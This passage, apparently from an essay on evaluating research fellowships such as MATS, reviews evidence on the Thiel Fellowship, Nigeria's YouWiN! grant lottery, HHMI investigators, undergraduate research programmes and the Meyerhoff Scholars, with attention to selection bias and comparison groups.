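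*Thiel Foundation Reveals 2024 Class Of Thiel Fellows* (Chowdhry, 2024) lists founders of Ethereum, Figma, Loom and the hotel company OYO among those fellows. Fortune (2025) credits the programme with more than $100 billion in business value. *From $200,000 grants to $100B startups* (Ngo, 2025) counts over 11 "unicorns", startups worth at least $1 billion, or about one for every 27 fellows. It is unclear how many of the other fellows founded a company that raised money.

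Emergent Ventures gives smaller and quicker grants. The economist Tyler Cowen runs it at George Mason University, where the Mercatus Center (2018) launched it with $1 million from Thiel's foundation. In answers published by the American Economic Association, Cowen says he makes the final decisions himself, deliberately doesn't advertise, and hears of new projects almost every day, usually from earlier winners. Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 50th cohort* (2025) lists grants ranging from diagnosing endometriosis with AI to "general career support" for someone at MIT.

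### What a few big successes can show

These programmes have a reasonable case for ignoring how their typical participant does. Suppose Entrepreneur First invests $125,000 in each of 40 companies, or $5 million, and 39 of them fail. If the other becomes worth $1 billion, and later investment has diluted Entrepreneur First's 8% stake to 4%, that stake is worth $40 million. The Thiel Fellowship can make a similar argument about its value to society. Three hundred grants of $100,000 come to $30 million, so the fellowship would have created more than it paid out if it caused more than 0.03% of the $100 billion.

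They can also argue that some people would never have started. According to F4 Fund's profile, Entrepreneur First aims to build companies "that would not otherwise exist". This must often be true in a narrow sense, because two strangers who met in the cohort would be very unlikely to have founded the same company without it, but each might have founded a different one. Two Thiel Fellows show how much a programme's influence on whether people start can vary. Dylan Field left Brown University to take the grant and start Figma, and might otherwise have finished his degree first. Vitalik Buterin had published the plan for Ethereum before becoming a fellow in 2014, so the grant can at most have helped him carry it out.

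A list of successes doesn't show how common each kind of case is. Someone who can persuade Thiel's foundation at 19 can probably persuade other investors too, and none of these programmes seems to report what happened to the strongest applicants it rejected.

Even with a comparison group, success this rare would be hard to interpret. Suppose 3% of people like these would found a billion-dollar company without help, and the grant raises that to 4%. Among 300 fellows, we would expect 12 such companies instead of nine. But if the grant did nothing, there would still be 12 or more by chance about one time in five. The companies' total value is even less informative, because a single company can account for much of it.

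Large successes also take years to appear. According to Cliffipedia's *Thiel Fellowship*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, the fellowship had achieved little by its fourth year, and in 2015 Thiel replaced its directors and let people as old as 22 apply. Field and Buterin were already fellows by then, but an evaluation in 2015 would have missed most of the value the programme now advertises.

### A lottery for $50,000 grants

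The best evidence on large grants to promising founders comes from Nigeria. In 2011 the government launched YouWiN!, a business plan competition for people aged 40 or younger. Almost 24,000 people applied for help to start or expand a business (McKenzie, 2017, *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*). After a quick first scoring, the organisers offered 6,000 applicants a four-day course on writing a business plan. Judges then scored 4,510 plans and chose 2,400 semi-finalists. The 480 with the strongest plans won grants automatically, and a lottery decided most of the remaining grants.

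The trial compares 729 lottery winners with 1,112 losers. Winners received about $50,000 on average, in four instalments. To get the last two, they had to reach fairly low targets for sales and hiring. The table gives the intent-to-treat estimates in percentage points, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Losers after 3 years | Effect after 3 years | Effect after 5 years |
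|---|---|---|---|
| New applicants running a firm | 54% | +37.3 (± 4.7) | +24.1 (± 5.5) |
| New applicants with 10 or more workers | 11% | +22.9 (± 5.5) | +11.1 (± 4.7) |
| Existing owners running a firm | 76% | +19.5 (± 6.1) | +9.5 (± 7.1) |
| Existing owners with 10 or more workers | 17% | +20.8 (± 7.8) | +12.7 (± 7.4) |

These are very large effects, and they lasted well after the payments ended, although the five-year survey took place during Nigeria's worst recession in 30 years. Owners might exaggerate the size of their firms, so interviewers also counted the workers they could see. After three years, new applicants who had won averaged about three times as many visible workers as those who had lost. The effect on average profits is less certain because a few very profitable firms strongly influence the average.

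The money itself seems to explain most of the gains. Winners bought more equipment and stock and hired more people, but they had no more mentors or business contacts than the losers and were no more confident in their abilities. Winning also did little to attract loans or outside investment, so certification can't explain the gains. This makes the result harder to apply to a founder in London or San Francisco, who has more ways to raise money. Only 7% of the existing owners in Nigeria had ever had a formal business loan.

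Some of the growth may have come at other firms' expense. Winners probably took little business from the losers in the trial, because applicants were spread across many industries in a country of 170 million people, but they could have taken it from firms outside the competition. McKenzie found that winners were no more likely than losers to cut their prices, but this is only indirect evidence that they didn't take business from other firms.

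The lottery also made it possible to check people's guesses about the counterfactual. McKenzie (2016), in *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals*, asked winners how they would have fared without a grant and losers how they would have fared with one. Winners overestimated how much the grant had helped them stay in business and grow. Losers were roughly right about their chances of running a firm but greatly overestimated how much it would have grown. MATS asks its alumni for the same kind of guess, so their answers may well overstate how much the program helped them.

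### Large effects and poor predictions

Trained local business experts scored each of the Nigerian plans on ten criteria, typically spending 30 to 45 minutes per plan. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone compared these scores with how about 2,100 applicants were doing three years later. The scores did not predict who would still be in business, or how much their firms would sell or earn. Winners with higher scores tended to have more employees, but they had also received larger grants. Once the researchers controlled for grant size, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

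McKenzie and Sansone then tried three machine-learning methods, with 566 possible predictors for each applicant. They trained the models on 80% of the applicants and tested them on the rest. Among people who had not won grants, guessing that everyone would be running a firm was right 59% of the time, and the judges' scores did no better. The machine-learning models were right 60% to 66% of the time, and a short puzzle test of abstract reasoning alone was right 67%.

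Investors care most about finding the exceptional firms, and the models did slightly better at this. Random picks would include 10% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth. The firms the judges scored highest included 13% to 16% of them, and the better models' picks usually included about 20%. One model's picks included a third of the firms with the most employees, but each test group had only about 21 top firms, so that could easily be luck.

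A grant can have a large effect even when judges are poor at predicting who will succeed. Predicting success means comparing applicants with each other, whereas measuring the effect means comparing how the same applicants would do with and without a grant. Suppose judges divide 200 applicants into 100 high scorers and 100 low scorers. In each group, 11 people would build a firm with at least ten workers without a grant, and 34 would do so with one. The grant raises the success rate by 23 percentage points, but the scores are useless for predicting who will succeed.

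A score that predicted success would not necessarily identify the people who gain most from a grant, either. It would rate an applicant who was certain to succeed without help highly, but a grant to that applicant would be wasted. McKenzie and Sansone report that after three years, the effect of winning didn't differ significantly between applicants with high and low scores. The judges' scores were meant to identify promising firms, and they wouldn't have helped much in finding the people who most needed the money.

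Some selection may still be useful. Everyone in the study had passed the first screening and gone on to submit a full plan. About 64% of those invited to the course had a university education, compared with 5.5% of young Nigerians. It may be much easier to rule out people with little chance than to rank those who remain. McKenzie concludes that the competition was good at identifying people who could grow a business, but applicants who failed the first screening got no grants, so we don't know whether they would have gained just as much.

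When a programme has many qualified applicants, ranking them carefully after the first cut may add little. If so, the programme would lose little by choosing among the remaining applicants by lottery, and the lottery would make it possible to measure the programme's effect.

### Scientists funded for years at a time

The investigator programme of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American non-profit, is a closer parallel to research fellowships. It funds biomedical scientists under the motto "people, not projects". *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares HHMI investigators with scientists who relied mainly on project grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research.

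HHMI usually appointed scientists for five years and renewed them at least once. They could drop a line of research that wasn't working, their first review was lenient, and anyone who lost the appointment got two more years of funding. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a project that the scientist had described in advance. NIH reviewers often wanted preliminary results before supporting an idea.

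Azoulay and colleagues had no information on the runners-up for HHMI appointments, so they compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists in similar fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes. Interviews with HHMI's administrators suggested that its jury looked for highly cited papers from a scientist's own laboratory and for success in winning NIH grants. The researchers used these and other characteristics, including career stage and type of laboratory, to weight the prizewinners, much as Hallen and colleagues weighted rejected startups. They dropped 49 people who had no close match, then compared how each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes any fixed difference in talent or drive.

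By this method, appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%. The increase was 55% for papers in the top 5% by citations and 97% for those in the top 1%, though the last figure is imprecise (95% range roughly 23% to 215%). The gap appeared only four or five years after appointment, so an evaluation after two or three years would have found no effect.

HHMI investigators also published more failures, meaning papers cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. They published 31% to 37% more of these than the comparison group, depending on how the researchers weighted that group. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that investigators took more risks and as evidence that HHMI didn't merely pick rising stars. But under the same weightings, investigators published about 25% more papers overall, which would by itself produce more failures. The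 share of their papers that failed hardly rose. The estimate for papers in the bottom quarter by citations is too imprecise to show any change. Investigators also moved further from their earlier topics than the comparison group did, which is better evidence of risk-taking.

Matching scientists on past papers and grants doesn't account for what the jury saw in their plans. If the jury could recognise people who were about to do important work, those people might have done it on NIH money too. The gap took several years to appear, which is mildly reassuring, because it would probably have appeared sooner if the jury had been spotting breakthroughs already under way.

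The effects of freedom are also hard to separate from those of money. Nintil puts HHMI's support at about $1 million a year per investigator, whereas the average NIH project grant in 2007 paid $225,000 a year in direct costs. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that HHMI investigators did not publish more papers per dollar. A fairer test of long, flexible funding would give the comparison group the same budget as project grants.

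Citations can also reflect prestige. The Scientist reports that some papers written before an appointment gained citations just after it, although the papers had not changed. The effect was strongest for younger authors and less prominent journals. Azoulay and colleagues consider this effect too small to explain their results. But Stuart found that closely related papers lost citations after HHMI announced its appointments, so part of the investigators' gain may be attention diverted from other scientists.

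HHMI also chose people with long records. Its investigators had finished their degrees about ten years earlier and had published 33 papers on average. Even if the whole estimated effect is real, it comes from giving proven scientists more freedom and money, which is much less risky than backing a 19-year-old with an idea.

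## Summer research for undergraduates

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) supports people much earlier in their careers than HHMI does, when many have never worked in a laboratory. In its Research Experiences for Undergraduates (REU) programme, a university or field station typically takes ten students for ten weeks in the summer. Each student gets a stipend and works on a project with a faculty mentor. The University of Washington, which hosts some of the students at its marine laboratory, says they come from colleges with limited research opportunities.

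NSF's Research Experiences for Undergraduates (REU) programme funds students in two ways. A site grant pays for a group of students each summer for three years, and a supplement pays to add students to a research project NSF already supports. *Lessons and recommendations from three decades as an NSF REU site* dates the programme to 1987 and puts its spending between 2002 and 2017 at $1.12 billion, or about $70 million a year.

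Its current size is harder to establish. NSF's *Research Experiences for Undergraduates (REU)*, a call for proposals last updated in August 2026, lists $84.8 million for about 1,350 awards, but NSF first posted the call in 2023 and has made cuts since. Zhang (2025), in *Funding Cuts Hit STEM Career Pipelines*, reports that NSF terminated 15 active site grants in April 2025. By researchers' count, NSF had made only 52 REU grants so far that year, compared with about 200 in a normal year. In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), NSF asks for just $15.0 million for REU. Congress may not agree, since AERA's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request Proposes Deep Cuts to Education Research* (2026) contrasts the administration's proposals with Congress's recent actions.

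One of the terminated grants would have given Portland State University $500,000 over three years for eight to ten students each summer, or between $17,000 and $21,000 per student. At that price, $84.8 million would pay for 4,000 to 5,000 students, and $15 million would pay for 700 to 900.

### Rejected applicants at five field sites

Alan Wilson of Auburn University and colleagues (2018) followed 176 applicants to five REU sites in field biology or ecology for the summers of 2009 to 2011. Half had been accepted, and the other half were rejected applicants with similar demographic characteristics. Adam Summers, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington that it had been unclear whether such programmes "actually boost people up or just stir the pot". The participants were 48% more likely than the rejected applicants to pursue a doctorate in STEM.

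The university's announcement doesn't give the percentages behind the 48%, so readers can't tell how large the gap is or whether chance could explain it. A 48% higher rate could mean that 25 of the 88 rejected applicants and 37 of the 88 participants pursued doctorates, a gap of 14 percentage points with a margin of error of 14 points either way. It could also mean that the numbers were 50 and 74, in which case the gap would be 27 points and chance would be a much less likely explanation.

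Comparing participants with rejected applicants is better than comparing them with students who never applied, because rejected applicants also wanted to spend a summer doing research. But the people who ran the sites didn't choose participants at random. They could read applications and pick the students who seemed most promising, and two students of the same sex, ethnicity and year of study can differ greatly in promise.

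Suppose that 60% of very promising applicants and 20% of the others will pursue a doctorate whether or not they are admitted to a summer program. Suppose also that selectors are fairly good at identifying promise, so that 70% of the students they admit are very promising, compared with 30% of those they reject. Then 48% of participants will pursue a doctorate (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20), compared with 32% of rejected applicants (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20). Participants are 50% more likely to pursue one, even though the program had no effect on whether anyone did.

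Some rejected applicants probably found research elsewhere, which would make the programme look less useful than it is. Participants also won more awards and published more papers, but a summer of research gives students something to publish, so the extra papers are weak evidence of a lasting change. Summers had also mentored students at one of the host laboratories.

### Matching on more than demographics

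Larger studies have compared students on many more characteristics. Kevin Eagan and colleagues (2013) used a national sample and found that students who had done research were more likely to plan on graduate study than similar students who had not. *Making a difference in science education for underrepresented students* (2010), which appears to be an earlier version of the paper, criticises previous studies for covering single institutions and relying on alumni's memories.

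The 2013 study's weakness is that its outcome is students' stated intention to go to graduate school, which is easy to say, especially in a programme that encourages them to go. The National Academies' *Undergraduate Research Experiences for STEM Students* (2017) cites a check on one widely used survey. The check found that students' ratings exaggerated how much more likely they had become to attend.

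Hurtado, Eagan and colleagues, in *Reversing Underrepresentation*, dealt with this by looking at who had actually enrolled. They surveyed 7,331 people with STEM degrees from 471 colleges, seven years after the students had started college. They weighted the sample so that those who had done research resembled those who had not in school grades, test scores and family background. They also accounted for whether students had wanted an advanced degree or a career as a research scientist when they started college.

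Before this adjustment, people who had done research were about 17 to 21 percentage points more likely to have entered a STEM graduate or professional programme than those who had not. The adjustment reduced the gap by 6 to 8 points, to 9 points for structured research programmes and 14 for research with faculty. Measured differences between the two groups therefore explained between a third and a half of the original gap.

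Differences the researchers couldn't measure may explain some of the rest. Their information about students' ambitions dates from the start of college, so they couldn't account for interests that developed later. A student who discovers genetics in the second year, for example, will be more likely both to look for a place in a laboratory and to apply for a doctorate. Only 24% of the people the researchers could reach answered the later survey. The study also includes only people who completed a STEM degree, so if research helps students finish one, the study misses that benefit.

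Another approach is to compare students who did more research with students who did less. Carter and colleagues (2009) studied a multi-year scholars programme at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, that required everyone to do some research during the academic year. Students in the most structured or longest projects were more likely to enter a STEM doctorate. But one of the structured options was designed for students who already planned to do a biomedical PhD, so those plans may explain both the research and the doctorate.

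*Undergraduate Research Experience and Post-graduate Achievement Among Students from Underrepresented Groups* (Barker, Messier and colleagues, 2023) used administrative records instead of a survey to study 10,143 students at California State University's 23 campuses. All had joined LSAMP, a federally funded programme that supports students from underrepresented groups in STEM. Some did research with a faculty mentor, and others received only advice, academic help or other support. The study matched the two groups on grades, subject, family income and other characteristics. Among students who had started at the university as first-years, 15% of those who did research later earned a STEM graduate degree, compared with 6% of those who did not. Among students who had transferred from another college, the figures were 17% and 9%.

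The same study found a much larger gap in completion of STEM bachelor's degrees. Among students who had started as first-years, 86% of those who did research completed one, compared with 54% of the others. This gap is hard to take at face value, because students have to stay at university long enough to do research. Suppose 100 students enrol and 30 leave before any research places open. Of the 70 who remain, half do research, and 80% of each half graduate. The graduation rate is then 80% for those who did research (28 of 35) and 43% for everyone else (28 of 65), a gap of 37 points even though research had no effect. Matching students on their characteristics at entry doesn't solve this problem.

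It probably inflates the figures for graduate degrees too. If everyone with a STEM graduate degree first completed a STEM bachelor's degree, about 17% of the STEM bachelor's graduates who had done research went on to earn a STEM graduate degree (15 ÷ 0.86), compared with 11% of those who had not (6 ÷ 0.54). The gap is then about 6 points instead of 9, although this calculation also removes any real effect of research on finishing the first degree. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure research caused the differences without random assignment.

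### The Michigan trial

The University of Michigan's Undergraduate Research Opportunity Program runs during the academic year rather than the summer. First- and second-year students spend about ten hours a week on a professor's research project, for credit or pay. Nagda and colleagues (1998) grouped similar applicants, chose at random who in each group got a place, and measured how many students had left the university by the autumn of 1994.

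What Works Clearinghouse's review, *Undergraduate Student-Faculty Research Partnerships Affect Student Retention* (2016), gives results for 1,280 students and rates the trial as meeting the US Education Department's standards without reservations. The margins of error below assume that half the students in each row were in the programme.

| Students | Left: participants | Left: control group | Difference in percentage points |
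|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7% | 10% | −3 (± 3) |
| Black | 10% | 18% | −8 (± 7) |
| White | 3% | 6% | −3 (± 3) |
| Hispanic | 12% | 11% | +1 (± 10) |

The result for Black students is the most convincing but still imprecise. The evidence for white students is borderline. What Works Clearinghouse marks the difference for them as statistically significant, while the National Academies' review describes it as not significant. There were too few Hispanic students to learn much about them.

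Inside Higher Ed reports that 75% of Black male participants at Michigan graduated, compared with 56% of Black men in the control group. The rate for all Black male undergraduates at the university was 57%, which suggests that the Black men who applied were not unusually likely to graduate. Selection therefore probably explains little of the 19-point gap.

Retention is only an early step toward a research career. Hathaway and colleagues (2002) found that 82% of Michigan students who had done undergraduate research went on to graduate or professional study, compared with 65% of those who had not. The National Academies treats this as a comparison between applicants who were randomly given places and those who were not. If that is correct, it is the best available evidence that undergraduate research leads to further study.

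The comparison may not be so clean. Hurtado and colleagues describe the study as an experiment in one passage and group its result with simple descriptive comparisons in another. What seems to be the earlier version of Eagan's paper lists the same study among those that asked alumni to look back. The labels "research" and "nonresearch" also leave it unclear whether the researchers moved control-group students who had found a laboratory on their own into the research group. If they did, the groups would no longer be the ones the lottery created, and the more determined members of the control group would make the programme look more effective.

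The estimated effects do not shrink consistently as study designs improve. For graduate study, matching cut a raw gap of 17 to 21 points to between 9 and 14, but the Michigan follow-up found 17. That study was older, covered one campus and counted courses outside STEM. For staying in college, the matched Californian data showed a 32-point difference, while the Michigan trial showed only 3 points. This comparison is a little unfair, because only 10% of Michigan's control group left, so the programme could not have improved retention by more than 10 points.

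The Michigan trial also ran before undergraduate research was widely available, so its control group had fewer alternatives than rejected applicants have today. A similar trial now might show a smaller effect even if the research experience were just as good.

In 2017 the National Academies found that most studies could not account for students' initial interest or motivation, and that many relied on students' own reports of what they had gained. They suggested using national degree records to follow people after college, as Barker and colleagues later did. In *BUILDing pathways to health-related research careers in biomedical and behavioral sciences*, Arruda, Vu and colleagues (2025) followed students from another research training programme in California for up to six years after graduation, also using a matched comparison group. There seems to be no newer lottery study of undergraduate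 research, although researchers have used a lottery to study a summer programme for high-school students.

### Longer projects and better mentors

Students who do research for longer generally have better results. Barker and colleagues found slightly stronger associations for students with two or more years of research. In a study at another university, grades were higher among students who had done more than one semester of research, but not among those who had done only one. The National Academies also reports that students who completed all of a three-semester research course at the University of Texas at Austin were more likely to graduate with a STEM degree than similar students who had not taken it.

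These comparisons don't show that a longer project would help the same student more. People who dislike research or struggle with it tend to stop early, so those who remain are more committed. An intent-to-treat estimate for the Texas study would be more informative because it would count everyone who started the sequence, including those who left after one semester.

Starting research earlier is not clearly better. CIC's *Early exposure to undergraduate research positively impacts later academic performance* (2023) summarises a study that tried to account for selection into research. Doing research in the first year raised students' satisfaction with college and their grades in the fourth year, but it did not affect whether they stayed in college or intended to go to graduate school. If so, improving students' grades may not be enough to turn them into researchers.

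The evidence on mentoring is thin for something so important. Hurtado and colleagues found a larger gap for research with faculty than for structured programmes, as we would expect if contact with a professor mattered more than the workshops around it. But some students get these places by approaching a professor themselves, and they may be unusually determined. Other studies they cite link faculty support to plans for graduate study, and find higher ambitions among students who collected or analysed data than among those who only reviewed the literature. But professors may give the more interesting work to students who already seem likely to continue.

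A programme could learn more about how mentors affect students by randomly assigning admitted students among equally suitable mentors. Otherwise, it is hard to tell whether good mentors make their students better researchers or choose students who would have done well anyway.

### Changing plans or confirming them

Many students who apply for research programmes already want to be researchers. *A comparison of applicant and accepted student characteristics to research training programs* reports that third- and fourth-year applicants to three programmes typically had some research experience and a solid interest in graduate school. In one survey cited by the National Academies, only 19% of students who had done research had a "new" expectation of getting a PhD. Other studies found that students started with high expectations, which research confirmed or clarified.

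For some people, the change is larger. Hurtado and colleagues describe a study by Villarejo and colleagues of alumni from a biology programme, 24 of whom had settled on a biomedical PhD. Eleven of those 24 had not considered a research career when they entered college, and Villarejo and colleagues credited the research experience with redirecting them. That may be true of some, but they had also taken several years of science courses by then, and students often change their plans at college.

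A programme can have an effect by keeping students interested in a career they already planned to pursue. The National Academies describes a study of RISE, a federally funded research programme for students from underrepresented groups in biomedical science. Participants did not become more interested in scientific careers, but similar students outside the programme lost interest. Suppose 80% of participants want a research career both before and after a programme, while the share in a comparison group falls from 80% to 65%. The programme's effect is 15 percentage points, but a survey of participants alone would show no change. The RISE result is only suggestive, because the study did not report whether the comparison students had the same access to research.

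Safety fellowships may work similarly for people who are already committed. For the MATS scholars who had expected to do alignment research even without the programme, the fellowship could do more to keep them in the field than to bring them into it.

A summer in a laboratory can also persuade students not to become researchers, if they find that they dislike the slow pace or the repeated failures. Students in several of the studies used research to find out whether graduate school was right for them. In one set of interviews, internships and other professional placements gave students many of the same benefits as research, but only research helped them decide whether to pursue a PhD.

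Most of these studies can't show how often this happens, because they count only how many students continue. If, out of every 100 students, research attracts 15 who would not otherwise have done a doctorate and puts off 10 who would have, the measured effect is a gain of 5 percentage points. An average effect of zero, like the one on first-year students' intentions, could also mean that some students were attracted and as many were put off.

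Being put off research can be a good result, like closing a weak company early, if it spares someone years on a doctorate they would have abandoned, but it is a loss if that person would have become a good scientist under a better mentor. To tell which happened, an evaluator would have to follow the people who left research as carefully as those who stayed.

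## The Meyerhoff Scholars and the effect of a cohort

The Meyerhoff Scholars Program at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), which Carter and colleagues studied, offers students a place in a laboratory and support through all four years of college, in the hope that they will earn doctorates in STEM. According to The Baltimore Banner, Freeman Hrabowski, for many years UMBC's president, and the philanthropist Robert Meyerhoff founded it in 1988. The first students, who arrived in 1989, were all Black men. Black women could join from the following year, and since 1996 the programme has taken students of any background who want to see more people from underrepresented groups in science.

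Selectors consider applicants' grades, scores on the SAT (a college admission test), research experience and interest in a research career, and interview the strongest candidates. In the six weeks before their first year, new scholars attend an intensive "summer bridge", where they take courses and get to know each other. They then live together for a year, study in groups, and get tutoring and close academic advice. Staff help them find research placements and internships. The earliest cohorts had full scholarships, but awards now range from $5,000 to $22,000 a year. Cohorts have 20 to 60 scholars, according to The Hechinger Report.

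### Scholars and decliners

Maton and colleagues (2016), in *Outcomes and Processes in the Meyerhoff Scholars Program*, followed African-American students who received offers from the program for entry between 1989 and 2004. Of the 479 who joined, 28.6% completed a STEM PhD, compared with 6.0% of the 249 who declined and went to college elsewhere. The scholars were 4.8 times as likely to complete one. The gap is 23 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

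UMBC's website gives a multiple of 7.5 instead of 4.8. The 7.5 is a ratio of odds, so it does not mean that scholars were 7.5 times as likely to get a doctorate. Odds are the share of people who got a doctorate divided by the share who didn't. They were 0.40 for the scholars (28.6 ÷ 71.4) and 0.064 for the decliners (6 ÷ 94). The ratio between them is 6.3, or 7.5 after adjusting for grades, test scores, sex and year of entry.

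Missing data can't explain the gap either. Maton and colleagues left out 29 scholars still working on doctorates, as well as 25 scholars and 11 decliners they could not trace. If none of the missing scholars finished and all of the missing decliners did, the rates would still be about 26% for scholars and 10% for decliners.

Both groups had passed the same selection, so the selectors' judgement can't explain the gap, but the applicants' own choices might. A student set on a doctorate has good reason to accept a place in a programme designed to lead to one, while a student who is also considering medicine or industry may prefer to go elsewhere. Maton and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that everyone admitted had expressed a strong interest in a STEM PhD. Selectors were looking for that interest, though, so applicants had a reason to express it even if they were unsure.

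Suppose that 30% of students who are set on a doctorate will complete one at any college, compared with 3% of the others. If 60% of those who accept an offer and 30% of those who decline are set on a doctorate, then 19% of the scholars and 11% of the decliners will complete one even if the programme does nothing. That gap of 8 points is much smaller than the real gap of 23. For selection alone to produce the real figures, 95% of the scholars and only 11% of the decliners would have to be set on a doctorate. Selection could therefore account for a good part of the real gap, but probably not all of it.

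Some reasons for declining would bias the result in the other direction. The decliners averaged slightly higher SAT verbal scores (638 compared with 623), and some may have turned UMBC down for a more prestigious university. If they were the stronger students, the study understates the programme's effect on the scholars.

The decliners also attended different colleges, so the study compares the combination of Meyerhoff and UMBC with whatever colleges the decliners chose. If many of them went to universities where Black students tended to drop out of science, some of the gap comes from those universities' failings. If they went to places with better laboratories and more famous professors, the programme had to overcome a disadvantage. UMBC itself is unlikely to have caused the early results. *Replicating Meyerhoff for Inclusive Excellence in STEM* (Sto. Domingo, Sharp and colleagues, 2019)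 reports that only one African-American UMBC graduate had earned a STEM PhD before the programme began.

A student choosing between offers needs to know the combined effect of the programme and the college, but a university thinking of copying the programme needs to know what it would add to the education its students already get.

The share of scholars who completed a STEM PhD rose from 21.9% among those who entered between 1989 and 1996 to 36.5% among those who entered between 1997 and 2004, while the decliners' rate barely changed. The programme may have improved with practice. But as it became known for producing PhDs, it may also have attracted more students who already wanted one, which would have made the decliners a worse comparison group each year.

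Government reviewers have been cautious about the earlier research. What Works Clearinghouse's *African American College Students Excelling in the Sciences* (2021) assesses a study that Maton, Hrabowski and Carol Schmitt published in 2000. Reviewers had found in 2016 that the study did not meet the organisation's standards, because the researchers had not shown that the groups they compared were equivalent at the start. In 2021, reviewers rated it as meeting the standards "with reservations", but the findings they listed compare the scholars' college grades with those of white and Asian students at UMBC. The scholars averaged 3.16 out of 4 in science, engineering and mathematics courses, compared with 2.79 for the white students and 2.92 for the Asian students. Only the difference from the white students was statistically significant. The rating is therefore not an endorsement of the comparison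 with decliners or of the later figures on doctorates.

A safety fellowship could use people who decline its offers in the same way, but it would need a lot of them. About a third of the students in the Meyerhoff study turned down their offers. Even if a third of the people MATS made offers to declined, MATS would need about six rounds to collect as many decliners as the study had.

### A similar fellowship with no visible effect

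The Mellon Mays Undergraduate Fellowship started in the same year as Meyerhoff and has similar aims, though it covers the humanities and social sciences as well as some sciences. Each college chooses up to about five fellows a year, usually students near the end of their second year. Fellows get a mentor, a stipend for research, regular seminars meant to build a group identity, and help with student loans if they go on to a doctorate.

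*An Evaluation of The Mellon Mays Undergraduate Fellowship's Effect on PhD Production* (Prenovitz, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) estimates that about a quarter of fellows will complete a PhD. Among students from underrepresented groups who graduated from the same colleges when those colleges weren't taking part, the figure is about 4%. The 21-point gap is close to Meyerhoff's. But in a 2007 survey, 67% of current and former fellows said they would or might have aimed for a PhD anyway.

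Prenovitz and colleagues looked at all the students from underrepresented groups at 32 colleges that joined the programme at different times, rather than comparing fellows with other students. If the fellowship leads more students to earn PhDs, the share of these students who earn one should rise after their college joins. They found no significant rise, and their main estimate rules out one of more than 0.4 percentage points.

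This is weaker evidence against the fellowship than it sounds, because fellows are a small share of the students in the study. The average college had about 140 graduates from underrepresented groups in 1985 and about 300 in 2005. A rise of 0.4 percentage points would mean 0.6 extra PhDs among 140 graduates, or 1.2 among 300. If all of those came from five fellows, the fellowship would have raised their chances of earning a PhD by 11 to 24 points. The study therefore makes the largest effects unlikely at colleges where fellows are a bigger share of the students, but it can't rule out a useful one.

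The study shows that a large gap between fellows and other students proves little. Meyerhoff's comparison with students who declined a place is stronger. Meyerhoff also starts earlier and gives students much more help, so it could well have a larger effect.

### Copies at Penn State and North Carolina

In 2013 UMBC began working with two larger universities to reproduce the programme. Pennsylvania State University started the Millennium Scholars Program, and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) started the Chancellor's Science Scholars. According to Sto. Domingo and colleagues, both universities tried to keep every major part of the original, including the summer bridge, early research, intensive advising, community service and regular evaluation. Their staff trained at UMBC for several weeks and sat in on its student selection, then met their UMBC counterparts by video every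 two weeks.

Some details differed. Penn State paid full tuition and housing, while UNC at first paid only part. The grades students needed to stay in the program and the number of years they had to live on campus also varied.

The copies at UNC and Penn State each started with about $0.5 million a year from the state or the university. By the fourth year, that had grown to $2.0 million at UNC and $2.6 million at Penn State. If each had four cohorts of about 30 students by then, that comes to between $17,000 and $22,000 per student a year, about what an REU site spends on one student for one summer. UMBC was spending $1.5 million a year of state and university money on Meyerhoff, but it relied more on grants.

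The table compares the first cohort at each university with recent Meyerhoff cohorts. The last column includes students who entered a combined medical and research doctorate.

| Cohort | STEM degree within four years | Started a doctorate after four years |
|---|---|---|
| First Meyerhoff cohort | 31% | 10% |
| First UNC cohort | 67% | 21% |
| First Penn State cohort | 80% | 50% |
| Recent Meyerhoff cohorts | 72% | 48% |

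Sto. Domingo and colleagues, who include leaders of all three programmes, conclude that the copies immediately matched or exceeded the original. Penn State's results do look impressive, but the first Meyerhoff cohort is easy to beat, because UMBC was still working out what to do and many of the students took longer than four years to graduate. UNC's 21% is well below the recent Meyerhoff rate. UNC's first class had 25 scholars, according to Carolina Alumni, so 21% is about five people, and the difference from the first Meyerhoff cohort's 10% could easily be chance.

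A second comparison uses other students at the same universities, matched on ethnicity, sex, academic interests, school grades and test scores. Between 91% and 94% of the scholars in the three programmes stayed in STEM, compared with 78% to 80% of the matched students, and the scholars also had higher grades. Comparing students at the same university avoids one weakness of the study of decliners. But unlike the decliners, the matched students had not been through the programmes' selection, so selection may explain some of the difference.

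UNC had a better comparison group available in the finalists it didn't select. It interviewed 87 finalists for its first class, with an average SAT mathematics score of 721 out of 800. Those who missed out would have been much more like the scholars than students matched on their records, but the published study doesn't say what happened to them.

UNC could even have drawn the last few places by lot. It had 87 finalists for 25 places, so it had to turn many of them away however it chose. Maton and colleagues worry that random assignment would deny worthy students a programme that seems to work, which would be a serious objection if there were room for everybody.

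### After the federal cuts

In 2019 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, gave $6.9 million to bring parts of the programme to the University of California's Berkeley and San Diego campuses. At UNC, the lead donor gave another $7.5 million for full scholarships.

Since 2025 the Trump administration has opposed programmes that favour particular racial groups, and many similar schemes have lost their funding. The Transmitter's *NIH nixes funds for several pre- and postdoctoral training programs* reports that NIH cancelled many training grants, including many that supported scientists from underrepresented groups. CalMatters (2025) found that several California campuses had lost NIH programmes that prepared undergraduates for doctorates. In Rhode Island, NIH ended a scholars programme, then restored it after the university appealed. CBS News' *University of Maryland's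 School of Education under federal investigation* reports that by autumn 2026 the federal government was also investigating programmes at the university's College Park campus that aimed to diversify the teaching profession.

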